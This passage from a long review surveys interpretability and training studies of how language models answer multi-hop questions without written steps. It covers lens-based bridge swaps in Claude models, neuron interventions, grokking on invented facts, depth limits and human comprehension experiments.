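The swaps also provide a rare measurement of the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. For 90 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the bridge without using the lens. To build the probe for China, for example, they averaged hidden states over prompts that imply China in different ways, then subtracted the average for all bridges. They split the resulting direction into a combination of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. They call the space of such combinations the J-space.

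The J-space part made up only about 10 to 15% of the probe direction, measured by variance. Swapping that part alone changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. The remainder's effect also came mostly through the J-space, because later layers could restore the new bridge there. When the researchers prevented this, its success rate fell to 6%. Most of what the probe detects about the bridge therefore seems to contribute little to the second hop.

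### Three numbers in order

A two-hop question has only one intermediate result, but the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 has two, 21 and 42, before the answer, 49. When Opus 4.5 solved it without writing out any steps, the lens showed none of these numbers in the first third of the network. All three then rose in the lens's rankings together, but 21 reached first place at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

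Gurnee and colleagues checked this order without using the lens. They averaged hidden states over many sums whose first result was some other value, subtracted the average for sums whose first result was 21, and added the difference at one layer at a time. Adding it around layer 71 changed the final answer, but adding it earlier or later had no effect. The same method worked for 42 around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers. A natural explanation is that once the network has computed 42, it no longer needs 21.

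They also swapped numbers and operations in Sonnet 4.5. In each case below, the new answer became the model's top prediction.

| Replacement | What remains to be calculated | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The first two rows are the most informative because the same number, 63, leads to different answers depending on which result it replaces. We would expect this if later layers carry out the rest of the calculation. If 63 only pushed the output towards a particular number, both swaps would have the same effect.

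The steps don't quite match the written sum. Sonnet seems to merge "× 2" into a single doubling operation. The lens doesn't show the first addition, only its result, 21, after the model has computed it. Swapping 4 or 17 has essentially no effect on the answer.

This example shows that the intermediate results are present, appear in order and are used, which the two-hop studies rarely show together. However, it is a single illustrative calculation, and because the researchers sampled only 25 layers, the boundaries between steps may be less sharp than they look. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found a similar arrangement in models trained on questions with up to four hops. Interventions showed that shallower layers handled the earlier bridges and deeper layers handled the later ones.

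A clear order of steps may also be easier to find in arithmetic than in questions about the world, because 4, 17, 2 and 7 give the model no clue to 49 until it has done most of the calculation.

### The same information, used in some tasks only

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and set several tasks that depended on the language. The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in all of them. They then replaced Spanish with French in the hidden states of the question.

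The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language. Its answer for a famous author who wrote in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the currency used before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when the task was to continue the passage, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. Results were similar across eight passages.

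The model must have used information about the language to continue in Spanish, but evidently not the copy that the lens reads. A representation can therefore be essential for answering one question about a text and irrelevant to another task on the same text. A researcher who tested only the continuation might have wrongly concluded that the model never uses that copy.

### SQuAD survives, two-hop questions don't

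Gurnee and colleagues removed many of these representations at once to see which abilities depend on them. At each token, they found the ten most active lens directions and deleted them from the hidden state across a range of layers. They kept the direction for any word that the intact model predicted as a likely next word, so that the deletion would affect intermediate results more than the answer.

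Sonnet 4.5 normally scored close to 100% on the 50 two-hop prompts, but the heaviest deletion reduced its score to nearly zero. The same deletion made almost no difference on SQuAD. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the model could still extract facts from passages about as well as before.

The full set of 14 tasks shows a similar split. The deletion also barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judgements of sentiment and judgements of grammatical acceptability. But the model performed well below an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and answering trivia questions from memory. On school mathematics problems, the deletion did much less harm when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

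Much of the evidence about BERT comes from models fine-tuned on SQuAD, including the maps in which "detention" separates from its passage, the gradient study by Ramnath and colleagues, and the measurements of when answer tokens become distinct. If a large language model can answer SQuAD questions without the representations it needs for two-hop questions, the phases in a SQuAD model are poor evidence of how a model infers Austin from Dallas.

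Earlier results also suggest this, since few SQuAD questions require combining sentences and five layers of BERT were nearly enough for the dataset. Extracting an answer from a passage may require little more than matching the question to one sentence.

Answering SQuAD questions may still involve sub-tasks, because the deletion removes only what the lens can express as words, and a model could resolve a pronoun or recognise a name using other representations. Claude is also a very different model from BERT, and nobody has tested BERT in this way.

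The comparison also varies both the number of steps and whether the model is given the facts. SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer, whereas the two-hop prompts require the model to recall the facts. The drop on trivia questions suggests that recall, or producing an answer freely, may account for part of the difference. A fairer comparison, which the battery did not include, would put both facts in the prompt, as in the Emily story, and test whether the model still fails two-hop questions when it can answer one-sentence questions.

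### When a swap fails

Even in the two larger Claude models, 30% of the bridge swaps failed. The models may have answered some of those questions by a shortcut that doesn't use the bridge, but the swapping method also caused some of the failures. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often in the same models, so a swap can fail just as easily because its direction is inaccurate.

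The success rate also depends heavily on the subject. In another experiment, the prompt itself named a country, month, animal or number and asked for one of four facts about it. Swapping France for China inside the model changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to match. For countries, 42 of 48 swaps worked, but none of the 48 swaps of number words did. In total, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and doubling their strength raised that to 101.

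Most failures occurred where the lens had found little of the original concept. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may either handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that don't match the words. In the arithmetic example, swapping the results that the model had computed changed its answer, but swapping the numbers given in the prompt did not. Replacing the 7 made the matching new answer much more likely, but still less likely than 49, and replacing 4 or 17 did almost nothing. A model may have less need to put information into the J-space when it can take it from the text.

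The lens also has only one direction per token, so it can represent "spider" but not a name that the model splits into several tokens. The researchers built a variant for longer words by averaging hidden states at points where a given word was about to follow. With it, they replaced Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the nationality in the model's answer changed from Russian to German, which the original lens couldn't achieve. However, the variant sometimes shows the answer too early, much like the tuned lens.

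The reviewer adds that errors in the directions probably do more harm in interventions than in reading. A slightly wrong direction can still put "Texas" near the top of a list, but researchers who use it to delete the concept of Texas may remove only part of it and disturb something unrelated.

#### The unreadable first third

In roughly the first third of each Claude model, the lens shows mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing of this kind or the lens fails to read it. An experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that something changes at that depth. They fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the hidden state followed the blend smoothly, but from about layer 38 it settled on one country or the other.

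The gap matters for the dispute over whether the bridge or the answer comes first. In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues first found the bridge, on average, in the first third of the network, and Liu and colleagues first found the answer to four-hop questions, on average, in the same third. If the lens has the same blind spot in Llama, it can't settle which comes first.

It is also unclear how well the method works on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* could not reproduce the lens's claimed correction for differences between layers. Gurnee and colleagues studied large commercial models and left open whether smaller ones have a comparable J-space.

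### How many neurons does it take?

Researchers sometimes intervene on particular neurons instead of directions. In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer was "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked what a demonstration like this can establish.

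His version of the question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", with Simba as the bridge. He wrote 20 such questions and tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, keeping the 10 or 11 questions that each model could answer clearly. For each question, he set 12 chosen neurons to the values they had when the model answered only the first part, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model's answer then began with the bridge in 26 of 32 cases across the three models, but never did so when he changed random neurons instead.

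Yavuz made the model stop at the bridge it already had, whereas replacing Texas with California gave the model a new bridge and checked whether the second step followed from it. Changing a few neurons at the last token can change whether the model gives the intermediate or the final answer, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model used Simba to reach Scar.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that made "Simba" the preferred answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. On some other chains, a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of the correct answer. A set of neurons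 that changes an answer may therefore be only one of several that can.

A simpler experiment gives stronger grounds for caution. Yavuz set 12 neurons in a smaller model to zero while it answered multiple-choice questions about capitals. The correct answer's lead over the alternative fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, which would normally count as evidence that the 12 neurons matter to the answer. He then gave them the values they had on other capital questions, and the lead hardly changed, because their values were almost the same on every question. The model needed these neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

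The same doubt applies to any experiment that only deletes something, including the bulk deletions in Claude. It applies much less to swaps that produce "Sacramento" or "133", because a constant background signal can't determine which new answer appears.

Yavuz's neuron groups for the two-hop chains depended on the question. Changing them worked on rewordings of the same chain but had only a small effect on other chains, so the result doesn't support the idea that one set of neurons handles the second step of every question. Part of the effect was disruption, though, because values taken from an unrelated chain also removed most of the correct answer's lead. Yavuz changed neurons only at the last token, so he would have missed any more general mechanism at earlier positions.

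## Training models on controlled facts, and the limits set by depth

When a bridge swap fails in Claude, the model may have memorised the answer, but outside researchers can't check its training data to find out. Researchers who train a model on invented facts write every fact and question it sees, so they can hold back particular two-hop questions and be sure that no document linked the subject to the answer. They can also change one thing at a time, such as how often a fact appears in training.

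### Memorising first, combining later

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 of these relations, each leading to another randomly chosen entity, for a total of 40,000 facts. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer to complete these facts and to answer two-hop questions about them. Each question was a string of three symbols, equivalent to "Dallas, state, capital", with "Austin" as the answer.

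Wang and colleagues trained the model on every fact individually. During training, 95% of the facts (the practised facts) also appeared in two-hop questions, while the other 5% (the isolated facts) did not. The researchers then tested the model on new two-hop questions, some combining two practised facts and others combining two isolated ones.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly, but no more than 9.2% of the new questions about practised facts. It had apparently memorised the answers. With further training, its accuracy on those new questions rose to almost 100% after around 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The model did not improve on questions about isolated facts, even after 2 million steps.

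To see what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and an intervention. For the intervention, they changed one symbol in a question, recorded a hidden state, inserted it into a run on the original question and counted how often the prediction changed. After grokking, the two steps were clearly divided at layer 5. In the Dallas example, the hidden state at "state" would represent Texas by layer 5, while the one at "capital" would still represent only that word. The layers above would then combine the two to find Austin.

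When the model was still memorising, the logit lens already showed the bridge at layer 5, but changing this hidden state had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew as the model learned to handle new questions. This is unusually clear evidence that a model can represent the bridge without using it. The bridge appears this early because "Dallas, state" is itself a fact that the model has learned to complete with "Texas", so it computes Texas whether or not a later step uses it.

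Wang and colleagues explain the switch from memorising to combining by how much the model has to store. In one of their main runs, the training data contained 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. A model that memorises has to store all 313,600, while one that combines needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. Training included weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero and so favours the solution that stores less. The switch came earlier with stronger weight decay and with more two-hop questions per fact. With 18 questions per practised fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

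### A fact in the wrong layers

Combining facts can require two copies of one, because a transformer's hidden states only move up through its layers. Such a model might have learned that Austin is the capital of Texas, but only as an isolated fact.

| Layers | "Texas, capital" | "Dallas, state, capital" |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Look up the capital of Texas and find Austin | Look up the state of Dallas and find Texas |
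| 6–8 | Pass Austin on to the output | Need the capital of Texas, but only layers 1–5 store it |

The model answers "Texas, capital" correctly and can work out that Dallas is in Texas. But it identifies Texas only after the layers that store the capital, so it would need another copy of that fact in layers 6 to 8. Two-hop training questions that end with the capital of Texas encourage the model to store one. If the fact is isolated, the copy in the lower layers is enough to answer every training question about it, so training does not encourage a second copy.

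Two further experiments support this account. In one, Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age. Neither age depends on the other, so the lower layers can look up both at once and the upper layers only have to compare them. No fact needs a second copy in the upper layers, and the model did succeed with isolated facts. In the other, they returned to two-hop questions but made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so that any fact stored in the lower half was also available in the upper half. The model then began to answer questions about isolated facts, though it learned this much more slowly than it learned to combine practised ones.

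Biran and colleagues explain the success of back-patching in much the same way.

### Which fact has to be familiar

If the storage account is right, only the second fact in a question needs an extra copy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). They built the same kind of invented world and added questions that mixed practised and isolated facts. They also trained a looped model, which passes its hidden states through the same layers twice.

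| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Succeeds | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Succeeds later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary model failed only when the second fact was isolated, as the storage account predicts.

Zhang and colleagues also found that an ordinary model represents the bridge differently depending on whether it appears in the question or has to be inferred. The word "Texas" in a question enters at the bottom layer, but when the model infers Texas from Dallas, the result appears halfway up. The researchers compared the two kinds of hidden state by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was about zero (−0.003) in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped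 model. The ordinary model's upper layers therefore have to learn to use Texas in an unfamiliar format as well as store facts about it. When the researchers trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, supplying the entities and relations as hidden states instead of words, the model improved substantially on the questions it had been failing.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar failure in ordinary English. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend, an enemy, and attributes such as a birthday and a university. A small model trained from scratch on these biographies correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Models with six times as many parameters did no better.

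Karmim and colleagues then tried nine kinds of extra training text about some of the people. For those people, the best mixture raised accuracy on two-hop questions to 76%. For everyone else, accuracy never rose above 2%. Sentences that named the friend didn't help on their own, whereas sentences that left the friend unnamed, as the test questions do, raised accuracy to 54%. The 76% is hard to interpret because the extra text covered the same people as the test, so the model may have memorized combined facts from that text. The researchers suspect that it learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% throughout.

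They conclude that a model can't combine facts about an entity unless pre-training has shown that entity in combined facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, October 2026) suggests that this is too strong. Venuto and Venuto returned to strings of symbols and changed only how the single facts appeared in training. Besides "Texas, capital", they trained the model on "blank, Texas, capital", where the blank was a meaningless placeholder. This puts Texas in the middle position, where the model has to work it out in "Dallas, state, capital".

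In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, this was enough for the model to answer two-hop questions about the isolated facts, even though it had still never seen those facts in a two-hop question during training. Accuracy eventually reached 100%. The change didn't work if only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, or if the researchers removed all two-hop questions from training. The practised facts seem to provide a link because they appear both in the new format and in two-hop questions.

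In a world as large as the one Wang and colleagues used, accuracy was still below 100% when training ended. Venuto and Venuto also measured only accuracy, so they can't tell whether the upper layers had gained copies of the isolated facts. But an ordinary transformer had learned to do what earlier work had achieved by sharing layers. The failure with isolated facts therefore depends on the training data as well as the architecture.

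### Teaching invented facts to large models

Models of this size have been trained only on a few thousand symbols or some invented biographies. Balesni and colleagues instead added invented facts to models already trained on large amounts of text, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one chain of facts, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included the single facts from all 693 chains, in 30 different wordings, and two-hop questions about 450 of the chains. The other 243 were used for testing.

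The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them in a chain of thought. When they had to answer without one, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two open models assigned the correct answer no higher probability than a random answer from another question.

Balesni and colleagues checked whether the order of storage could explain this. If a model stored its facts at random depths, the first fact in a chain would be in a lower layer than the second about half the time, so the model should get at least about half the questions right. It got almost none right. They then forced the right order in the 32-layer Llama model by training the first facts into roughly the bottom 12 layers and the second facts into the next 12, but the model still failed.

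This result is a problem for the simplest version of the storage account, in which a fact only has to be in a high enough layer. It fits better with the mismatch in format that Zhang and colleagues measured. During training, "Hay" appeared as a word in the question about her birthplace, but in the two-hop question Hay is available only as a result the model has computed from "Russ". Balesni and colleagues suggest much the same explanation. They also tried rewarding Llama for representing the bridge at layer 10, but it learned to do this only for the training questions.

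The number of training questions per fact may matter too. Their training data had one two-hop question for every two facts in the chains used for two-hop training, whereas Wang and colleagues' model was trained on several questions for every fact.

The result changed when one of the facts was real. The researchers taught Llama that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. It had learned only about 65% of the real facts, so it succeeded in about three out of ten cases where it had learned both. No earlier text could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so this is some of the best evidence that a large model can combine facts it learned separately.

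Balesni and colleagues don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. In all 17 of their sets, the invented fact came first and the real one second. The mixed questions from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this order may matter, since small models can also handle an isolated first fact. The second fact came from pre-training, where Scala had probably appeared in so many contexts that Llama's upper layers had learned to use it. If this explanation is right, Llama should fail when the order is reversed, with a real first fact that leads to Scala and an invented second fact about Scala.

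Llama also scored above zero on two invented facts when both had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. In the first case, it may have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing. In the second, it didn't have to retrieve anything from its weights, so where it stores facts no longer mattered.

### More hops need more data

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, by Yao, Du and colleagues, extended this kind of experiment to four hops. Their larger world had 500 people in five levels, with 20 relations leading from each person to people in the next level. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on all the individual facts and on a sample of questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The table gives the smallest sample they tried that raised accuracy on new questions above 80%.

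| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of questions needed by ten. Accuracy also rose abruptly, since training on half the required number of four-hop questions gave only 6.3%. Yao and colleagues describe the growth in questions needed as exponential, although three points are too few to establish its exact form. In their smaller world, with ten relations, the number needed grew four- to fivefold per hop.

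The cause seems to be the number of possible combinations of relations, not the number of facts in a question. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. Training order also mattered. A model that learned two-hop questions, then three-hop, then four-hop needed only 100,000 four-hop questions. Mixing in the easier questions from the start helped much less. The staged model developed the early lookups in its lower layers, then added later ones above them.

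In the four-hop model, changing the first bridge had the most effect at layer 1, changing the second had the most effect at layers 2 and 3, and the remaining steps happened in higher layers. All these steps happened at the last token, whereas Wang and colleagues' model found the bridge one token earlier. Word order probably explains the difference, because a left-to-right model can't look up Jennifer's teacher until it has read "Jennifer", which comes at the end of these questions. The token at which a model carries out a step therefore depends partly on the question's wording.

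### The argument from depth

Layers limit the number of steps for a simple reason:

1. In a single pass, a layer can use only results from the layers below it.
2. If each hop starts from the result of the one before, the lookups have to happen one after another.
3. If each lookup takes at least one layer, a question with $k$ hops needs at least $k$ layers.

The weak point is the assumption that the lookups must happen one after another. A model might merge "state" and "capital" into a single relation, "capital of the state containing", before it uses Dallas at all. Yao and colleagues prove a limit that holds even if the model merges relations. In their questions, all the relations come before the name, so a left-to-right model must process them without access to the name. Everything the model has computed about the relations must then pass through attention to the last few tokens. How much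 information attention can carry depends on the number of layers $L$, the number of attention heads per layer $H$, the length $d$ of a hidden state and the number of bits $p$ used to represent each number.

For some sets of relations, the number of different results of merging $k$ of them grows exponentially with $k$. The channel needs enough bits to tell all of these apart, and this gives

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

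If everything else stays fixed, the number of layers must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops. The proof assumes that the name in the question doesn't affect which tokens attend to which. It also applies only to the worst case, because some sets of relations allow shortcuts that need few layers.

The formula places almost no constraint on the depth needed for questions of ordinary length. The smallest GPT-2 has hidden states of 768 numbers and 12 heads per layer. At 16 bits per number, the formula's denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. It can't explain why models struggle with three or four. The interventions are much better evidence, because they show that training produced a model that looks up one bridge after another, although the theorem allows a much shallower computation.

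### Climbing a tree

Another small model shows both the limit set by depth and a way around it. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters to find paths through trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's connections, then the goal and the root, and the model has to write out the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

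The hard part is choosing which way to go at each fork. A node can have two children but only one parent, so it is much easier to start at the goal and work upwards. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task with written steps, and likewise treats finding the upward path as a sub-task that has to come before writing the downward one.

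The six-layer model does this internally. Its first layer joins the two ends of each connection and copies the goal to the last token. Each of the other five layers finds the connection leading to the current node and replaces that node with its parent, so the model can climb at most five levels.

If a layer's attention head supplies only the node three levels above the goal, its output for one tree should work equally well for any other tree with the same node in that position. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by swapping the outputs between such trees, and the model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps. This is a demanding test, because the swap would have removed any other information about the original tree that the model needed from that head.

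On longer paths, the model climbs the tree from several nodes at once. It does this at the positions of tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, then joins the pieces at the last token. Changing the hidden states at the reused positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little at five and a clear effect beyond that. Filler numbers may have helped Gemini 3 Pro with longer chains in a similar way. When the model can't work out the route, it uses a rule of thumb and avoids dead ends. A single small network can therefore work step by step, in parallel or by guessing, depending on the length of the path.

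The tree is in the prompt, so any layer can read any connection through attention, and the model doesn't need to store facts twice. It does need the same skill in each layer, which it learned by training on 150,000 trees. The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the connections from the bottom of the tree upwards, though the model seemed to work in much the same way on other prompts.

### From small models to deployed ones

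Specialised training of this kind strongly favours learning to combine facts, and training on ordinary text may not. Even after training on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, the 8-billion-parameter transformers in *Physics of Language Models* answered only about half of the simplest two-hop questions correctly, when guessing would have got a third right. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who ran the study, tried other wordings, subjects and architectures, but none made the two-hop answers reliable.

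This failure is more likely due to training on ordinary text, which gave the models too little incentive to learn the skill, than to limits on storage or depth. The prompt stated all the facts, and the larger transformers had 32 layers, while Brinkmann and colleagues' model managed five steps with six layers. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple multi-step examples early in pre-training. His models were only pre-trained, and he expects that larger ones may well learn the skill. Other companies' much larger models already answer two-hop questions almost perfectly when the facts are in the prompt.

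Like the small models, any transformer that runs once through its layers can't send a result back down to a layer that stores the fact it needs. The small models don't show how often this causes failures in a deployed model, because they saw each fact in only a few forms. A deployed model has read that Austin is the capital of Texas in thousands of different sentences, some of which probably required it to use Texas without reading the word, so it has had far more chances to store the fact at several depths and in a usable format. This would explain why deployed models answer many two-hop questions from memory, while models taught two invented facts answer almost none. It might also explain why deployed models do so much better when the bridge is a country than when it is a year, since countries link one fact to another in text far more often than years do.

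Small models show that a transformer can learn to work through sub-tasks in sequence when training makes this the easiest way to get the right answers. Deployed models may not share the order of layers found in the small ones, because ordinary text offers many easier ways. In an invented world with random links, "capital" and "state" don't help the model predict the answer until it has found the bridge. In real text, these words often help even without the bridge, and a model trained on it can learn associations that let it skip a step.

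Looped models may be an exception to the storage limit. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, looping also helped with real facts from Wikidata, where models answered 74 to 79% of questions correctly when only the second fact was isolated. GPT-6 Astra also has a looped design, but nobody has published a comparison with an otherwise identical model without the loop.

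## How people answer questions, and how model layers compare

Van Aken and colleagues likened BERT's phases to human reasoning without citing an experiment on readers. Psychologists have run many such experiments but disagree about how far people handle sub-tasks one at a time. Some theories divide understanding into stages, while others hold that grammar, meaning and context all influence it from the first word.

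### Theories with stages

Wendy Lehnert's book *The Process of Question Answering* (1978) offers the nearest human counterpart to a list of sub-tasks. Lehnert wrote a program, QUALM, that answered questions about short stories, and presented it as a theory of how people do the same. QUALM first sorted each question into one of 13 categories. ("Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a yes/no question but counts as a request.) It then worked out whether the question meant more than its literal wording, decided how much the answer should contain, and searched its memory of the story. The category comes early because it directs the search: a "why" question calls for a cause or a goal, and a "where" question calls for a place. Van Aken and colleagues tested BERT for something similar, question type, and found that it had no fixed place in the order.

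Around 1990, Arthur Graesser and colleagues developed a related theory, QUEST, and tested it on people. QUEST represents what a reader knows as a network of statements joined by links such as cause and goal. It identifies the type of question and the relevant bodies of knowledge, then narrows many statements down to a few by following only the kinds of link that suit the question, preferring statements close to the one being asked about, and discarding any that conflict with it. The tests relied heavily on people's ratings of how good answers were. These ratings show which answers people accept, but a person could reach the same preferences through different steps, just as a model can answer "Austin" without using Texas.

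Angela Friederici's 2002 model of sentence comprehension, based on electrical recordings from the scalp, has three phases. In her account, the brain builds a rough phrase structure from word classes alone from about 100 to 300 milliseconds after a word begins. From about 300 to 500 milliseconds, it works out word meanings and who did what to whom. After that, it combines the results and repairs conflicts. Part of the evidence is that a failure in the first phase seems to block the second. A word with an odd meaning normally produces a distinctive response at around 400 milliseconds, but may not do so if its grammatical class already makes it impossible in that position.

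*Linguistics and human brain*, a 2026 review, cites Friederici in describing how brain regions play different roles in language. Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, helps build and repair grammatical structure, while temporal regions support word meaning. Friederici's sequence also resembles the average order that Tenney and colleagues found in BERT, with grammar before meaning.

### Grammar, meaning and context together

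In 1994, MacDonald, Pearlmutter and Seidenberg argued against a separate grammatical phase. They proposed that readers know how often a word occurs in different structures and weigh this together with meaning and context. Someone who reads "The evidence examined" can already expect a phrase like "by the lawyer", because evidence doesn't examine anything. After "The witness examined", the reader is more likely to expect an object, such as "the photograph".

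Tanenhaus and colleagues (1995) tested whether what listeners see affects how they interpret a sentence's grammar. Participants wore an eye tracker and moved real objects on a table in response to spoken instructions such as "Put the apple on the towel in the box". Up to the word "towel", the towel could be either where the apple should go or where it already is. When the table held only one apple, participants looked at an empty towel, the wrong destination, on 55% of trials, but never did so when the instruction was "Put the apple that's on the towel in the box". When there was a second apple, they needed to know which one the speaker meant, so they tended to take "on the towel" as a description and rarely looked at the empty towel.

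The objects on the table therefore affected how people understood the grammar of the sentence while they were still hearing it. A purely grammatical stage could still come first if it lasted only a fraction of a second and finished before the eyes moved, but it would then have little influence on the interpretation.

An experiment in *Discourse Context and Sentence Perception* suggests that listeners also connect a phrase such as "the beer" to the preceding context as soon as they hear it, before the sentence ends. If so, people resolve coreference while they are still parsing the sentence, whereas CoreNLP parses it first. In that case, the sentences in which BERT revised an early label after processing more context are not evidence that it works differently from people.

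### Linking a sentence to an earlier one

For questions like the one about Emily, experiments on how readers join facts are more relevant than experiments on grammar. In *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract*, Clark and Haviland (1977) propose that people join facts in three steps. The listener separates what the sentence treats as already known (the given) from what it adds (the new), searches memory for a match to the given part, and attaches the new part to that match. In "The beer was warm", the given part is that a particular beer exists, and the new part is that it was warm.

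If memory contains no match, the listener may have to build one by inference, which Clark and Haviland call bridging. For example, a listener who hears "Horace got some picnic supplies out of the car" and then a sentence about "the beer" has to infer that the supplies included beer. This inference should take extra time, a prediction Haviland and Clark tested in 1974. Participants read a context sentence, pressed a button to see the target sentence, and pressed another when they felt they had understood it. For the first experiment, Haviland and Clark wrote 68 of these two-sentence sequences, in pairs that shared a target sentence. Each of the 16 participants saw only one sequence from each pair, so no one saw the same target twice.

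The table gives average reading times, in milliseconds, for the target sentence. In the comparison condition, the context stated the needed fact directly, for example that Horace got some beer out of the car.

| Target sentence | Context that required an inference | Fact stated | Fact inferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The beer was warm | Horace got out picnic supplies | 835 | 1,016 | 181 |
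| The beer was warm | Horace was especially fond of beer | 1,031 | 1,168 | 137 |
| This Christmas he got drunk again | Last Christmas he went to many parties | 1,323 | 1,397 | 74 |
| This Christmas he got drunk again | Last Christmas he couldn't stay sober | 1,323 | 1,388 | 65 |

The second row addresses the possibility that repeating a word could alone have made reading faster. In the first experiment, "beer" appeared in both sentences only when no inference was necessary. In the second, the word appeared in both contexts, and participants were still slower when they had to make an inference. This is good evidence that readers do something extra when a link is missing. It is less clear what they do, because the experiments measured only the time until participants felt they understood, and a delay doesn't show which of the three steps caused it.

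*In search of referents for nouns and pronouns* (Clark and Sengul, 1979) notes that understanding a pronoun such as "she" often means searching memory for a female mentioned in the last sentence or two. In dissertation research that Clark and Haviland describe, Frederick Springston compared "John said that Bill shot himself" with "John said that Bill shot him". People took longer with "him". Springston proposed that they try the nearest noun, Bill, first, find that grammar rules it out, and only then try John. A transformer's attention scores all the available tokens at once, so it does not search them in order, at least within a single layer.

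#### Unchecked facts

People don't always check the part of a sentence that they take as given. Clark and Haviland discuss an experiment by Hornby in which participants heard a sentence, saw a picture for 50 milliseconds, and judged whether the sentence was true. The picture might show a girl petting a cat. Participants missed the error 39% of the time when it was in the new information, as in "It is the boy who is petting the cat", and 72% of the time when it was in the given information, as in "It is the girl who is petting the dog".

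The glimpse was too short to take in everything, so participants had to choose what to look for, and they seem to have relied on the speaker for the rest. A two-hop question puts its first fact in the part of the sentence that people check least. For example, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes for granted that Dallas is in a state and asks for that state's capital. A model that skips the first fact may therefore be doing what a hurried person would do, though Hornby's participants were verifying sentences rather than answering such questions.

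#### Inferences nobody asked for

Readers could draw endless inferences from a story, and psychologists have long disputed how many they draw without a prompt. In 1992, McKoon and Ratcliff defended the minimalist view that, unless readers have a special goal, they automatically infer only what rests on easily available information or what they need to connect nearby sentences. Graesser and others defended the opposing constructionist view that readers also look for explanations, such as why a character acted. Clark had argued earlier, in *Bridging* (1975), that at least the inferences a speaker intends have a well-defined stopping rule.

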